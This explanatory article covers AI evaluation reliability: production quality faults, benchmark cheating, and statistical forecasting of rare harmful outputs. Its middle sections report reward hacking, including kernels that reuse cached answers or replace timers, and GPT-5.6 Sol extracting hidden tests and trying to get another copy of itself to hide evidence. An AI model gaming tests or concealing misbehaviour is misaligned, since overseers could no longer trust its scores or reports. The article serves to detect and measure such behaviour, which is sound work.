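Running the same input on different hardware is a good first test, since a fault that appears on only one kind of chip is unlikely to come from the model. But other conditions, such as server load, can also matter. Users of the Chinese company Zhipu AI's GLM-5 models reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters in long programming tasks. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a news summary of the company's *Scaling Pain* (2026), engineers could not reproduce the problem locally. When they imitated the live service and raised the load, it appeared in 3 to 5 requests per 10,000.

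One cause was the software's handling of the cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation at every step. Under heavy load, the software could reuse part of the cache before an earlier request had finished writing to it, so the model worked from the wrong data. According to the summary, a fix cut the rate of anomalies from over 1 to under 0.3 per 100,000. The summary does not explain why the rate before the fix was so far below the rate in the simulation.

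Zhipu also built a filter for such output. Its system uses speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. The main model accepts few drafts when the text is garbled and nearly all of them when it is repetitive, so the filter stops an answer if the acceptance rate gets too low or too high. This probably spares users a lot of nonsense. However, if a model were deliberately writing in code, its tokens might also be hard to predict and the filter could stop that answer too, so someone should read a sample of the answers it stops.

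Detecting faults this rare requires repeat sampling, which means running the same input many times and counting the failures. At 4 failures per 10,000 requests, an engineer needs about 7,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one. Repeating the test over time can also show when a change began. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* describes LiveNerf, a public tracker that asks Claude Opus 5.5 the same 78 hard questions every day and runs a second model as a control. If both models' scores dropped on the same day, the tracker itself would probably be the cause. But LiveNerf always uses the same setting for how long the model thinks, so it would not detect a change in the default setting that ordinary users get.

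Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces a new wave of complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the product around the model. Direct access to the models through Anthropic's API was unaffected. On 4 March, the company deliberately lowered the default thinking effort from high to medium to reduce long waits, then reversed the change on 7 April after users objected. On 26 March, it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. A bug deleted reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier decisions and seemed forgetful and repetitive to users.

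Rollback (restoring the earlier version to see whether the problem goes away) is harder to interpret when changes overlap like this. Reversing the first change on 7 April left the second in place for three more days, so a user could easily have concluded that the effort setting had not contributed to the problem. Anthropic had trouble reproducing the deletion bug partly because two unrelated experiments interfered, one of which suppressed the bug in most sessions. The company now plans to have more of its staff use the same version as the public.

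The third change was an instruction, added to the system prompt on 16 April, to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed that the length limits lowered scores by 3% on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A single bad result among many tests can be chance, but that is less likely when two models show the same drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

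Removing lines from a prompt one at a time to see whether a behaviour stops is a counterfactual test, an approach researchers also use to study a model's motives. It can mislead when instructions act together. If either of two lines is enough to cause the behaviour, removing just one changes nothing, so neither appears to be a cause. If the behaviour needs both lines, removing either one stops it, so each appears to be the only cause. Testing every combination solves this for three suspect lines, which need eight versions of the prompt, but 20 lines would need more than a million.

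A behaviour that began with an instruction can also continue after the instruction is removed. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate per response nearly 80 times as high as in the rest of ChatGPT. In training the personality, OpenAI had unknowingly given higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures, and the habit had spread to answers written without the personality's instructions. Goblins became more common in those answers during training by nearly the same proportion. A monitor that looked only at each personality's share of the mentions might have blamed the instructions.

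OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never had it but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, because its training had started before the company found the cause. OpenAI then told the model to avoid mentioning goblins in Codex, its programming tool, and published a command that lets users remove this instruction.

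## Test scores too large to believe

Users could see that something was wrong when Claude wrote Thai in the middle of an English answer. A very high test score raises less suspicion, because the developer was hoping for one. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced programs that ran up to 100 times as fast as the usual ones, then admitted within days that its system had cheated on some of the tests. In June 2026, METR, an independent group that tests AI models, got three scores for one OpenAI model. The highest was more than 20 times the lowest, and METR trusted none of them.

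### Sakana's fast programs

AI models run on graphics processors, or GPUs. Each basic operation, such as multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers), needs its own small program, called a kernel. Most developers use the ready-made kernels in PyTorch, a popular programming library. An expert can often write a faster kernel in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, but such experts are rare.

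Sakana had several language models do this work. The models wrote kernels, a test program checked and timed them, and the models then tried to improve on the fastest correct ones. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported the results on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. To score a kernel, the test program compares the kernel's output with PyTorch's on the same input, then divides PyTorch's running time by the kernel's.

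The new kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch on 186 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times. A few speed-ups were far larger. One kernel multiplied by a diagonal matrix 57 times as fast as PyTorch, and another was 129 times as fast on a chain of operations that began with a 3D convolution, a common step in processing video.

The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they had got past the correctness check through a flaw in the test code. Sakana confirmed this finding. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), an article on the electronics site Hackster, quotes the company's statement that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code".

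*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes an exploit of this kind. The test program runs the PyTorch version first, which leaves the correct answer in the GPU's memory. If the new kernel then receives the same memory for its output, it can do little or nothing and still appear to have produced the right answer.

Sakana apologised and tightened its test code. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* reports that Ha, the chief executive, told Nikkei Asia that the system had "cheated" and that preliminary results put the real gains closer to 10–100%. The original median gain of 52% falls within that range. The errors were mostly in the largest figures, though not all of those were false.

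### A speed limit set by the chip

A reviewer can tell that some speed-ups are impossible without finding the flaw in the test code, because every chip has a maximum rate at which it can calculate and move data. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, the group behind the benchmark, works through an example on Nvidia's H100 chip. The operation takes 137 billion arithmetic steps and moves 96 megabytes of data, which is consistent with multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers.

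The H100 can do about 990 trillion of these steps a second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. It can move about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. The chip can do both at once, so the longer time is the limit:

minimum time = max(arithmetic steps ÷ steps per second, bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

If a kernel appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds, the timer may be wrong, the kernel may have cheated, or it may use a method that requires less work. The lab advises a closer look even at times just above this limit, because the calculation assumes perfect use of the chip, which real programs rarely achieve.

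Several benchmarks of 2026 use such limits, mostly for scoring. *CUDABench* (2026) and Atrex-Bench, the benchmark in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), measure how close each kernel comes to the speed the chip could attain. They do this because a speed-up over PyTorch can be large simply because the PyTorch version was slow. In *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from Nvidia, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speed-up over PyTorch and its distance from the hardware limit. A kernel could be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum time the hardware allows.

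*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) also uses the limit to catch cheating. Its system strictly checks running times and gives a reviewer model the limit as a guide to how much work a legitimate kernel should do.

### When honest mathematics beats the limit

The limit holds only for a given amount of work, and a mathematical shortcut can sometimes reduce that work. A diagonal matrix has zeros everywhere except on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Suppose a program has to multiply a 3-by-3 diagonal matrix, with 2, 3 and 5 on the diagonal, by an ordinary 3-by-3 matrix. The standard method takes three multiplications for each of the nine numbers in the answer, or 27 in all, and 18 of those are by zero. A program designed for diagonal matrices can multiply the first row of the ordinary matrix by 2, the second by 3 and the third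 by 5, which takes nine multiplications and gives exactly the same answer.

On an imaginary chip that does one multiplication per nanosecond, the lower limit on running time calculated from the standard method would be 27 nanoseconds, but the shorter program finishes in nine. A filter that replaced any faster time with the limit would record 27 nanoseconds, and the shortcut would look like a perfect version of the slow method.

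The gap is wider at the size in the H100 example. The shortcut needs only about 17 million multiplications, so moving the data takes most of the time. Reading one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and writing another takes about 0.020 milliseconds, roughly a seventh of the supposed minimum. A cheating kernel that saved the right answer during the correctness check and copied it out during the timed run would take about as long, because it would also read one matrix and write one. A test program can still tell the cheat from the discovery by changing the numbers in both matrices before the timed run and checking the answer again afterwards.

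Lin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own limits, which they calculate from the sizes of the matrices and not the numbers inside them. Their score is 0.5 for a kernel that matches a baseline time and 1 for one that reaches the hardware limit:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + (kernel time − limit) ÷ (baseline time − limit))

With a baseline of 100 and a limit of 50, a kernel time of 40 gives a score of 1.25, which should be impossible. Capping the score at 1 would make it look perfect, and nobody would have a reason to look further. Lin and colleagues instead treat any time below the limit as an "audit signal": they review their calculation of the limit and inspect the kernel for cheating. This is better than rejecting the kernel automatically, which would discard the diagonal shortcut along with the copied answers.

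The diagonal example comes from KernelBench. Sakana's researchers returned to the benchmark later in 2025 with a new version of their system. Their paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), includes a kernel that is 51 times as fast as PyTorch on that task, close to the original claim of 57. The code really does multiply each row by a single number. But the PyTorch version did the multiplication inefficiently, so a programmer could have got much of the speedup by rewriting that version in PyTorch.

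Another kernel in the same paper, 124 times as fast as PyTorch, is harder to classify. The task ran a slow convolution, averaged the results down to one number and then applied softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the kernel skipped the convolution and used 1. Lange and colleagues call this cheating, but the answer is correct for the task as they set it. The error was in the task, so this is a set-up fault, and the kernel is useless to anyone who wanted a faster convolution.

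To get a more realistic average, they excluded nearly 90 of their 200 tasks for such weaknesses. Some, including the one behind the original figure of 129, had outputs that hardly changed with the input. For many others, they relied on a language model's judgement that the PyTorch version wasted work. The average speed-up fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times. The lower figure is a better guide to how much the system can speed up well-written code. However, spotting wasted work is also a useful skill, and excluding every task that allowed it removes the evidence that the system can do it.

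### Cheats that stay within the limit

A hardware limit catches only the most extreme false results. Suppose a legitimate kernel takes 0.40 milliseconds on the H100 example and a cheating one is recorded at 0.20. The recorded speed is twice the real one, but the time is still above the hardware minimum of 0.138 milliseconds, so the check raises no alert.

Lin and colleagues had agents write kernels for all 235 of their problems and rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for cheating. The most common cheat, in 6.4% of submissions, was to calculate with less precise numbers than the task required and then convert the answer back. Another 3.3% replaced the functions that measure time, 2.5% moved work to a part of the GPU that the timer did not cover, and 1.6% reused saved answers.

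Kernels that reuse saved answers can produce the most extreme speed-ups. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports speed-ups above 1,000 times from kernels that could return the stored result after the first run. To prevent this, Lin and colleagues check correctness on several random inputs and move the data to a new memory address before every timed run, so that a kernel can't use the address to identify an input. They also use a language model to read the code. They ban running work in several GPU streams at once, which blocks one type of cheat but also causes false alarms by blocking legitimate programs that use the same feature.

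A malfunction can produce a false speed-up without any cheating. Wafer, a company that works on AI-written kernels, describes one that seemed to be 104 times as fast as the original. The kernel had tried to use more of the chip's fast memory than was available and failed without an error message. It then returned whatever happened to be in memory, which was sometimes close enough to the right answer to pass. Wafer now runs each kernel again on the same input and requires the outputs to match bit for bit. This catches random output but not a saved answer, which is the same every time.

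Hidden inputs help against both. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) concludes that strict hidden testing is essential, but warns that if a model learns which hidden tests it failed, it could adjust its output to pass them without fixing the error. An evaluator who gives an agent many attempts therefore has to limit what the agent learns from each one.

### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Most software tasks have no hardware limit to compare a score with. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks. The tasks would take a person from a few minutes to a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

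METR summarises such tests with the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the length is the time a human would need, not how long the model runs. To estimate the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on short tasks towards zero on long ones. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, the curve has the form

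ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. It falls by b each time the task length t doubles, and it is zero, meaning the odds are even, when t equals the horizon h.

The difficulty was how to score runs in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

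| How METR scored the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| as failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| as successes | over 270 hours | not published |

The longest tasks in the test take about a day, but the highest estimate is over 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The top of the middle interval is 11,400 hours, which is more than five years.

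METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. The result depends too heavily on which runs METR recognises as cheating and how it treats them. Discarding those runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. A horizon above 270 hours is also far outside the range in which METR trusts its tests.

### How one set of runs gives three horizons

A toy example shows how the scoring rule can have such a large effect. Suppose a model passes 80% of 4-hour tasks without cheating. On 16-hour tasks it passes 40% honestly, cheats on 40% and fails the remaining 20%.

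| How the cheating runs count | Pass rate at 4 hours | Pass rate at 16 hours | Fitted 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| as failures | 80% | 40% | about 12 hours |
| discarded | 80% | 67% | 64 hours |
| as successes | 80% | 80% | no finite value |

At 4 hours the log odds of passing are 1.39. If cheating counts as failure, they fall to −0.41 at 16 hours, two doublings later. At that rate of 0.90 per doubling, they reach zero (a 50% pass rate) after 1.55 doublings, at about 12 hours. If the evaluator discards the cheating runs, 40 passes remain for every 20 failures at 16 hours. The log odds then fall only to 0.69, or by 0.35 per doubling, and reach zero after four doublings, at 64 hours. If cheating counts as success, the pass rate doesn't fall, so the curve never reaches 50%.

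A nearly flat curve also makes the fitted horizon extremely sensitive to small changes in the pass rates. If the last pass rate were 79% instead of 80%, the horizon would be about 18 billion years.

Discarding runs also makes the estimate more sensitive to chance. In the example, the ten runs at 16 hours include four honest passes, four cheating runs and two failures, so discarding the cheating runs leaves six. If one of the honest passes had been a failure, the horizon would drop from 64 hours to 16. If one of the failures had been a pass, the model would have done better on long tasks than on short ones, and there would again be no finite horizon. When cheating counts as failure, all ten runs remain, and the same changes move the estimate only between about 9 and 16 hours. METR's real test has many more tasks, but this sensitivity helps explain why its interval is so wide when cheating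 runs are discarded.

### Capability or honest capability

Counting cheating as failure is the best rule for someone who wants to use the model. It estimates how long a task they can hand over and still get an honest solution half the time, given how the model behaves now. The rule is less suitable for someone who wants to know the most the model could do, because a model that copies the answer might have been able to solve the task honestly. If the evaluator closed the loopholes in the toy example and the model then solved half of the tasks it had cheated on, its pass rate at 16 hours would be 60% and its horizon would be about 28 hours.

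Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have solved the tasks it cheated on as often as other tasks of the same length, which is two thirds of the time in the toy example. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, as people often do, the true success rate is lower and the 64-hour estimate is too high.

If cheating counts as success, the test measures how often the model can get its work accepted by any means. That matters to people who worry about AI systems finding and exploiting security flaws, but a time horizon is a poor way to express it, because the pass rate need not fall as tasks get longer. Copying an answer from a hidden file takes about the same effort whether the task would take a person 4 hours or 16.

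METR's usual rule is therefore the best of the three for a single headline figure, if readers treat it as a cautious estimate of what the model could do. The figure still depends on how much of the cheating METR detects. If its checks missed a quarter of the cheating in the toy example, the recorded pass rate at 16 hours would be 50%, and the horizon would be 16 hours instead of 12. The best way to measure honest capability would be to fix the loopholes and run the same tasks again.

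Publishing all three results at least let readers see how much depended on the rule. For its conclusion, METR turned to other evidence: scores OpenAI had shared from other benchmarks, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks, and that the model could not fully automate AI research.

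This conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence has limits. A trend can't rule out a sudden jump, and a horizon of 270 hours would have been one. The other scores came from OpenAI, whose model was being tested, and its communications and legal staff reviewed METR's post before publication, although METR says they did not change its conclusions. The comparison with other benchmarks is the stronger argument, since a model that could really do seven weeks of work should stand out on more than one test. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the coding-model company Poolside, describes the same reasoning. One of Poolside's models rose by 20% on a software benchmark over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it first on the public ranking. Its other scores did not jump, so the staff suspected cheating and soon found the exploit.

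### The cheating was real

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was genuine behaviour, whatever its true time horizon is, so an evaluator who discards the score should still keep the runs. The same tendency can cause harm outside a test, as Hugging Face found the following month.

METR notes that the wording of the instructions and of the prompts in its test software can change how often a model cheats. But clear instructions are not enough to stop the cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the AI safety institute MIRI, reprints a 2025 METR result in which a model cheated in 70% of runs even when the prompt asked it to solve a problem "without taking any shortcuts". The review also finds that many of this year's cases look deliberate, partly because models often discuss the exploit in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before acting.

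METR was somewhat reassured by how visible the misbehaviour was. OpenAI had avoided training the model on its chain of thought, because such training would have given the model a reason to hide its intentions there. OpenAI had also monitored its internal use of the model closely enough to find incidents and share them. If these methods caught ordinary cheating, METR argues, they would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. However, in some incidents the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR therefore warns that if a future model appears to cheat much less, it may have learned to avoid detection.

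## Forecasting a model's rarest outputs from a small sample

METR distrusted the 270-hour horizon partly because it lay far beyond the longest task in the test. Developers face a similar problem when they estimate how often a model will do something very rare. They may test a few thousand prompts before release, but users will send millions or billions. If a model behaves well on 3,000 test prompts, the developer can be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about one prompt in 1,000 (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). A service that handles a million prompts a day could still produce hundreds of failures in that time.

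Even a million test prompts may be too few to reveal a model's rarest outputs. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. Testers would probably miss such a prompt, but ten billion prompts from users would include about a hundred of them.

### Near misses

A model that answers every prompt in a test safely may still give a harmful answer if the same prompts are repeated thousands of times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five models 313 harmful questions, 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. With random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B,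 the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Another AI model judged these answers, and even rare mistakes by the judge can distort the results. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, and each question is sampled 10,000 times, about 63% of questions will appear to have produced a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. Someone needs to read the flagged answers before trusting rates this low.

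In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly from Anthropic, use near misses to forecast failures. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that a randomly sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. This measures how close a prompt comes to producing the behaviour, which a single answer can't show. They then forecast the highest elicitation probability among many more prompts than anyone has tested.

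Extreme value theory deals with questions of this kind. Engineers use this branch of statistics to estimate the worst flood in a century from a shorter record. One of its main theorems is that, for many different distributions, the largest value in a sample follows one of only three families of curves as the sample grows, after suitable rescaling. Jones and colleagues assume that their data belong to the Gumbel family, in which the highest values follow a straight-line rule. They justify this choice by a loose analogy with how models improve during training, so the best evidence for it is the accuracy of the forecasts.

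### From ten prompts to a forecast

The forecast starts by converting each elicitation probability p into a score (all logarithms here are natural):

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, and any score, however high, converts back into a probability below 1. The researchers then take the ten highest scores and estimate S, the share of all prompts that would score higher than each one. In a test of 1,000 prompts, S is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 10 in 1,000 for the tenth. They fit a straight line through the ten points:

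log S = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. In a deployment of n prompts, the worst one should score about as high as the level that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a

The published paper has a minus sign before b in this last formula, but that sign does not follow from the line above it. The final step converts the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

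Suppose the highest elicitation probability in a test of 1,000 prompts is 1 in 10,000, the tenth highest is 1 in a million, and the others lie on the line between them.

| Number of prompts | Forecast probability for the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

Written as powers of ten, the probabilities have exponents of −6, −4, −2.67, −1.78 and −1.19. Each tenfold increase in prompts divides the exponent by 1.5. No prompt in the test came close to producing the behaviour reliably, but the worst of a million prompts would produce it about once in 15 tries.

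A developer may care more about the chance of getting at least one bad answer from the whole deployment. That chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance of a bad answer to prompt i, and it can be high even if every pᵢ is small. With 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

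Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. They mostly measured the probability that a model would output one specific harmful sentence, because the model can compute this in a single pass. Using 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

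The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even those errors were small in absolute terms.

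Fitting a bell curve to all the scores is simpler but did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model. The bell curve depends mainly on ordinary prompts, which provide little information about the tail. The difference was greater when the researchers forecast the share of prompts that would exceed a given probability, with average errors of 3.7 orders of magnitude for the bell curve and 0.8 for the line.

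The researchers also sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 100 or 500 for each of 10,000 prompts, and counted those that contained a key term. The average forecasting error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Part of the improvement may come from the narrower range of probabilities, since 100 answers can't give a non-zero estimate below 1%. More usefully, the forecasts predicted 75% of the cases in which some deployment prompt had an elicitation probability above 50% but no test prompt did.

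Another experiment used multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and moving the model's own weights or other important information elsewhere. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts and forecast the highest probability of the misaligned answer. On average, the forecast probability was off by 0.05. A developer most needs a forecast when no system prompt in the test has raised that probability above 50%. In those cases, the error was 0.14, against 0.18 for the bell curve. The researchers acknowledge that choosing an answer from a list is quite different from acting.

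These results support forecasts for deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the test, if users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test. Jones and colleagues could not check forecasts for billions of prompts, because finding the true answer would cost too much. They also did not test what happens when attackers adapt to the model.

### When the test lacks the dangerous kind of prompt

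Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts labelled as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

They trace errors like this to three causes. First, with only ten points, chance moves the line, and the usual way of estimating S tends to make the forecast slightly too high. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that their own forecasts tended to be too high. Second, the true tail may curve away from the line in either direction. Third, the test may lack a rare kind of prompt that the deployment contains, which makes the forecast too low. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 uses a trick that always works on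 the model. A test of 1,000 prompts has only an 18% chance of including one, but a deployment of 100,000 will include about 20.

Better statistics can't fix a forecast if a model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to be easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large mock deployment, measure the error in forecasting the deployment from the test, and adjust the model to reduce it. They block any adjustment that would reduce the error by raising a risk score. In a game where the model must never reveal a password, their method reduced the squared forecast error on new prompts by a factor of about 60. Training the model directly to lower its risk reduced the worst-case risk about as much as their method did, but reduced this error by a factor of less than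 6.

This is promising, but the game is artificial, and the training set probably has to contain the rare trick for the model to learn from it, so a new trick would still go undetected.

### Making rare answers common

Testers can also look for rare failures directly. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which means sampling from a version of the model that fails more often and then correcting for the difference. They create the unsafe version by steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity as it writes. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how much less likely the real model was to write it:

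estimated probability = (1 ÷ k) × the sum, over the harmful answers, of (probability under the real model ÷ probability under the unsafe model)

Suppose the unsafe model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and each of these answers is 1,000 times less likely under the real model. A sample of 500 answers from the unsafe model will contain about 50 harmful ones, each with a weight of 1/1,000. Adding the weights gives 0.05, and dividing by the total number of answers, 500, gives an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000 for the real model. Sampling the real model 500 times would most likely produce no harmful answers.

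This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many answers. But if the real model sometimes fails in a way that the unsafe model almost never does, a small sample will miss that failure and the estimate will usually be too low. The method also estimates the risk of one prompt at a time, and innocent rewording could change that risk by several orders of magnitude.

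*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that samples only from the original model, so it doesn't need an unsafe one. At intervals, the method uses signals from inside the model to identify partial answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event, and devotes more of its sampling to them.

### Estimating events that no sample contains

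All these methods depend on observing failures or near misses. A model that recognised when developers were testing it, and behaved well for that reason, might show neither. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophe without finding any input that causes one. ARC argues that even a very good deceiver would occasionally mistake a test for real use, so its chance of doing something catastrophic during testing would be tiny but still higher than a harmless model's.

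ARC illustrates the idea with an imaginary detector that flags an action as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 ways at once. Researchers might find a separate feature inside the model that produces each kind of extremity, and measure that each feature is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active together is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, which is too small to measure by sampling. But if the same unusual prompts switch on all 20 features, the features are not independent, and the true probability could be as high as 1 in 100.

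One of ARC's methods starts by describing the inputs with a multidimensional bell curve. It fits another bell curve to the activity in the network's first layer, uses that to approximate the next layer, and so on up to the output. Each fit mainly reflects typical activity, so the method can lose the rare patterns that matter most. ARC acknowledged that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling.

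*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) reports ARC's main experimental comparison, which used very small language models with one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random input would make a model rank a particular token first. To find the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, they ran the models on more than four billion random inputs of each type.

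"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares importance sampling, which here means searching for inputs that make the model produce a rare token, with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity. One extrapolation method splits each recorded internal state into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. A thousand real states then give a million artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare token even if no real state did. Importance sampling did better overall, and both approaches beat plain random sampling.

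*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) questions this ranking. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities before scoring them, which is impossible when a real model's failure rate is unknown. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and gave an estimate of zero. Recombining internal states avoided zeros, but it overestimated the rarest events because the two parts of a state are not really independent.

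Parulekar and Liu's method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If one internal state in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on for seven stages, the event has a probability of 1 in 10 million. At each stage the method keeps the states that passed and generates more like them, so it never has to find a state that passes all seven thresholds in one go. To generate these states, it has to assume how internal states are distributed. Assuming a bell curve typically gave about five times the error of assuming a heavy-tailed Student t distribution.

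The staged method was usually less biased, but recombination did better when the scoring heavily penalized underestimates, because its errors were mostly overestimates. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model might reasonably prefer recombination too, since overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it. These results have little bearing yet on commercial chatbots, which have far more layers and can do harm with many different sentences.

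The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since turned to simpler problems. In an October talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) described ARC's move to networks with random weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets the narrower goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows. Parulekar and Liu report that a 2026 method for wide random networks can do this without any samples, even for some rare events. In 2026 ARC also opened a public contest to improve its estimates for such networks.

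Random networks have learned nothing, so much work remains. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the eventual plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until that estimate is acceptably small. Training a model against an estimate also rewards it for fooling the estimator, so the plan requires an estimator that is robust to this pressure.

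### What a cap or a discard does to the forecast

A forecast from the highest readings depends on an accurate record of those readings. Suppose someone had removed the ten highest probabilities from the earlier example with 1,000 prompts as likely grading errors. The line through the next ten would forecast a probability of about 1 in 60,000 for the worst of 100,000 prompts, instead of the original 1 in 60. The new forecast is lower than the 1 in 10,000 that the test had already measured.

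Suppose every run of an AI agent gets a severity score of at least 1, and the probability that the score exceeds x is 1/x. In 10,000 runs, about 10,000/x will exceed x, so the highest score should be near 10,000, the second near 5,000 and the tenth near 1,000. An analyst plots the logarithm of the fraction of runs above each severity against the logarithm of that severity, fits a line to the ten highest scores, and extends the line to forecast the highest severities in a million runs.

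| What happens to readings above 100 | Ten highest readings on record | Forecast worst case in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| kept | about 1,000 to 10,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| capped at 100 | all 100 | none, because no slope can be fitted |
| discarded | about 91 to 99 | about 120 |

The cap makes the problem obvious, since ten identical readings look odd. The discard removes about 100 runs but leaves a record that looks normal. The remaining top ten are close together, so the fitted line is about 24 times too steep and the forecast is too low by a factor of about 8,000. The line still accounts for roughly 90% of the variation in the ten points, so an analyst who didn't know about the discard would have little reason to doubt it.

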